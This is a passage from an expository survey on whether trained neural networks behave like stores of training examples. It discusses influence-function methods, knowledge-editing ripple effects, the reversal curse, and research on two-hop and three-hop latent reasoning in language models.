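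Influence-function estimates have further errors when applied to neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) found that the estimates often disagree with the results of retraining. They better match the results of continuing to train from the finished weights while reducing one example's importance and keeping the network's predictions close to its old ones.

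*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses TRAK, a popular method that replaces the network with a kernel machine and then estimates the effect of leaving out each example. The approximations can cause large errors, but TRAK still separates highly influential examples from weakly influential ones, so its rankings are more trustworthy than the sizes of its estimates.

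Some checks on these methods don't remove anything. For example, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trains the finished model for one more step on the 128 training sequences with the highest scores for a query, then measures how much more likely the target text becomes. A good result shows that the method found useful training data, but not that the model was using those sequences to make its predictions before the extra step.

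Experiments that change a trained network are more informative, and they mostly count against the idea that it stores separate examples. Irie and colleagues trained their digit classifier further on photographs of clothing, using the same ten outputs. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. Adding clothing photographs to a nearest-neighbour store would hardly affect its predictions for digits, because a digit's closest neighbours would still be digits. In the trained network, the new updates interfered with the old ones. The network keeps only the sum of its updates, so it cannot undo the damage by leaving out those from clothing.

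Researchers can run a closer version of the test on language models, because they can edit a single fact in the weights. If an edit gives someone a new mother, the model's answers about that person's siblings and grandparents should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) reports that the editing methods tested failed to make such changes consistently, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Editing methods have since improved, and a poor edit could be the fault of the method rather than the model, but on present evidence ordinary networks fail the editing test. Single examples can strongly affect what a network learns, but nobody has shown that changing one in the weights changes the network's predictions as it would change those of a learning algorithm run on the examples.

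### Combining facts from separate documents

In the combination test, researchers train a language model on several facts in separate documents and then ask a question that requires more than one of them. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning first.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports the most striking successes. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one. A single distance leaves a circle of possible locations, so the model needed several documents to work out the city. It could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs (x, f(x)) could define f and calculate its inverse. The paper reports that this ability is unreliable, especially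 in smaller models and for complex patterns.

These models clearly combined information from many documents, but they may have done so during training. Each gradient step could adjust the model's internal representation of the unnamed city to fit one distance slightly better. By the end of training, the representation would be close to that of Paris, and the model could answer the question with only a lookup. Learning a coin's bias is even simpler, since it takes only a running average. Both results are at least as consistent with ordinary learning during training as with a learning algorithm that runs at prediction time.

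The reversal curse is harder to reconcile with a store of examples. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. A program with a table of parents and children could search either column. Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they can do the reasoning.

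An outer product has the same limitation. If W = vkᵀ, reading with either k or v returns a multiple of v, so v cannot retrieve k. This is only an analogy for a deep network, but Grosse and colleagues (2023) found a similar dependence on order in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. A training text's influence fell to nearly zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query.

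When the data contain enough connections between facts, training can produce weights that reflect them, so the curse isn't a fixed limit of transformers. When Basareh and colleagues trained models on data with symmetric relations, where each fact implied its reverse, the models used this regularity to store more facts. They did the same with facts that followed from two others. These results show that the models compress related facts, but leave open when the models work out the connections.

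Two-step questions are a better test of when the computation happens. Answering "When was the director of this film born?" requires the director's name and then that person's birth date. If no training document connects the film with the date, a model that answers immediately has probably combined the two facts in its forward pass.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. When a question required combining two invented facts from separate documents, which is almost exactly the situation in the combination test, the models did no better than chance without written reasoning. They could succeed if one of the facts was a real one from their original training, or if both invented facts appeared together.

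*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains models to form intermediate reasoning states. On two-step questions about facts from the fine-tuning data, this method did about as well as written reasoning and more than 20% better than other methods that don't use written reasoning. The gap suggests that the facts were already in the weights and that most methods didn't train the models to combine them.

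A model may fail to combine facts even when they are in its prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, gives models three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Among models trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, only transformers with 8 billion weights did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

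Much larger models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Greenblatt tested commercial models on real facts from their training. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of two-step questions and about a third of three-step questions, while GPT-4 answered only about 10% of the two-step ones. Some of the answers might have appeared directly in the training data, which is harder to rule out with real facts than with invented ones. Still, the improvement is large enough that the failures of smaller models shouldn't be taken as permanent. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably better still.

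The best models partly pass the combination test, for chains of two or three familiar facts. Running elimination on a training set of 100-bit parities takes far more steps, numbering in the thousands. In other settings, most of the combining happens before prediction, as with feature reuse in MAML.

Written reasoning lets a model take more steps than one forward pass allows. The model can recall one fact from its weights, write it down, recall the next, and then combine them as it would any text in its context. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, models that failed to combine two invented facts when answering immediately could do so when they reasoned in writing. In principle, a model could recall a whole list of training examples this way and run elimination on them. But it would have to recall every example accurately, and the recovery results suggest that large models can do this only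 for a small, often repeated part of their training data.
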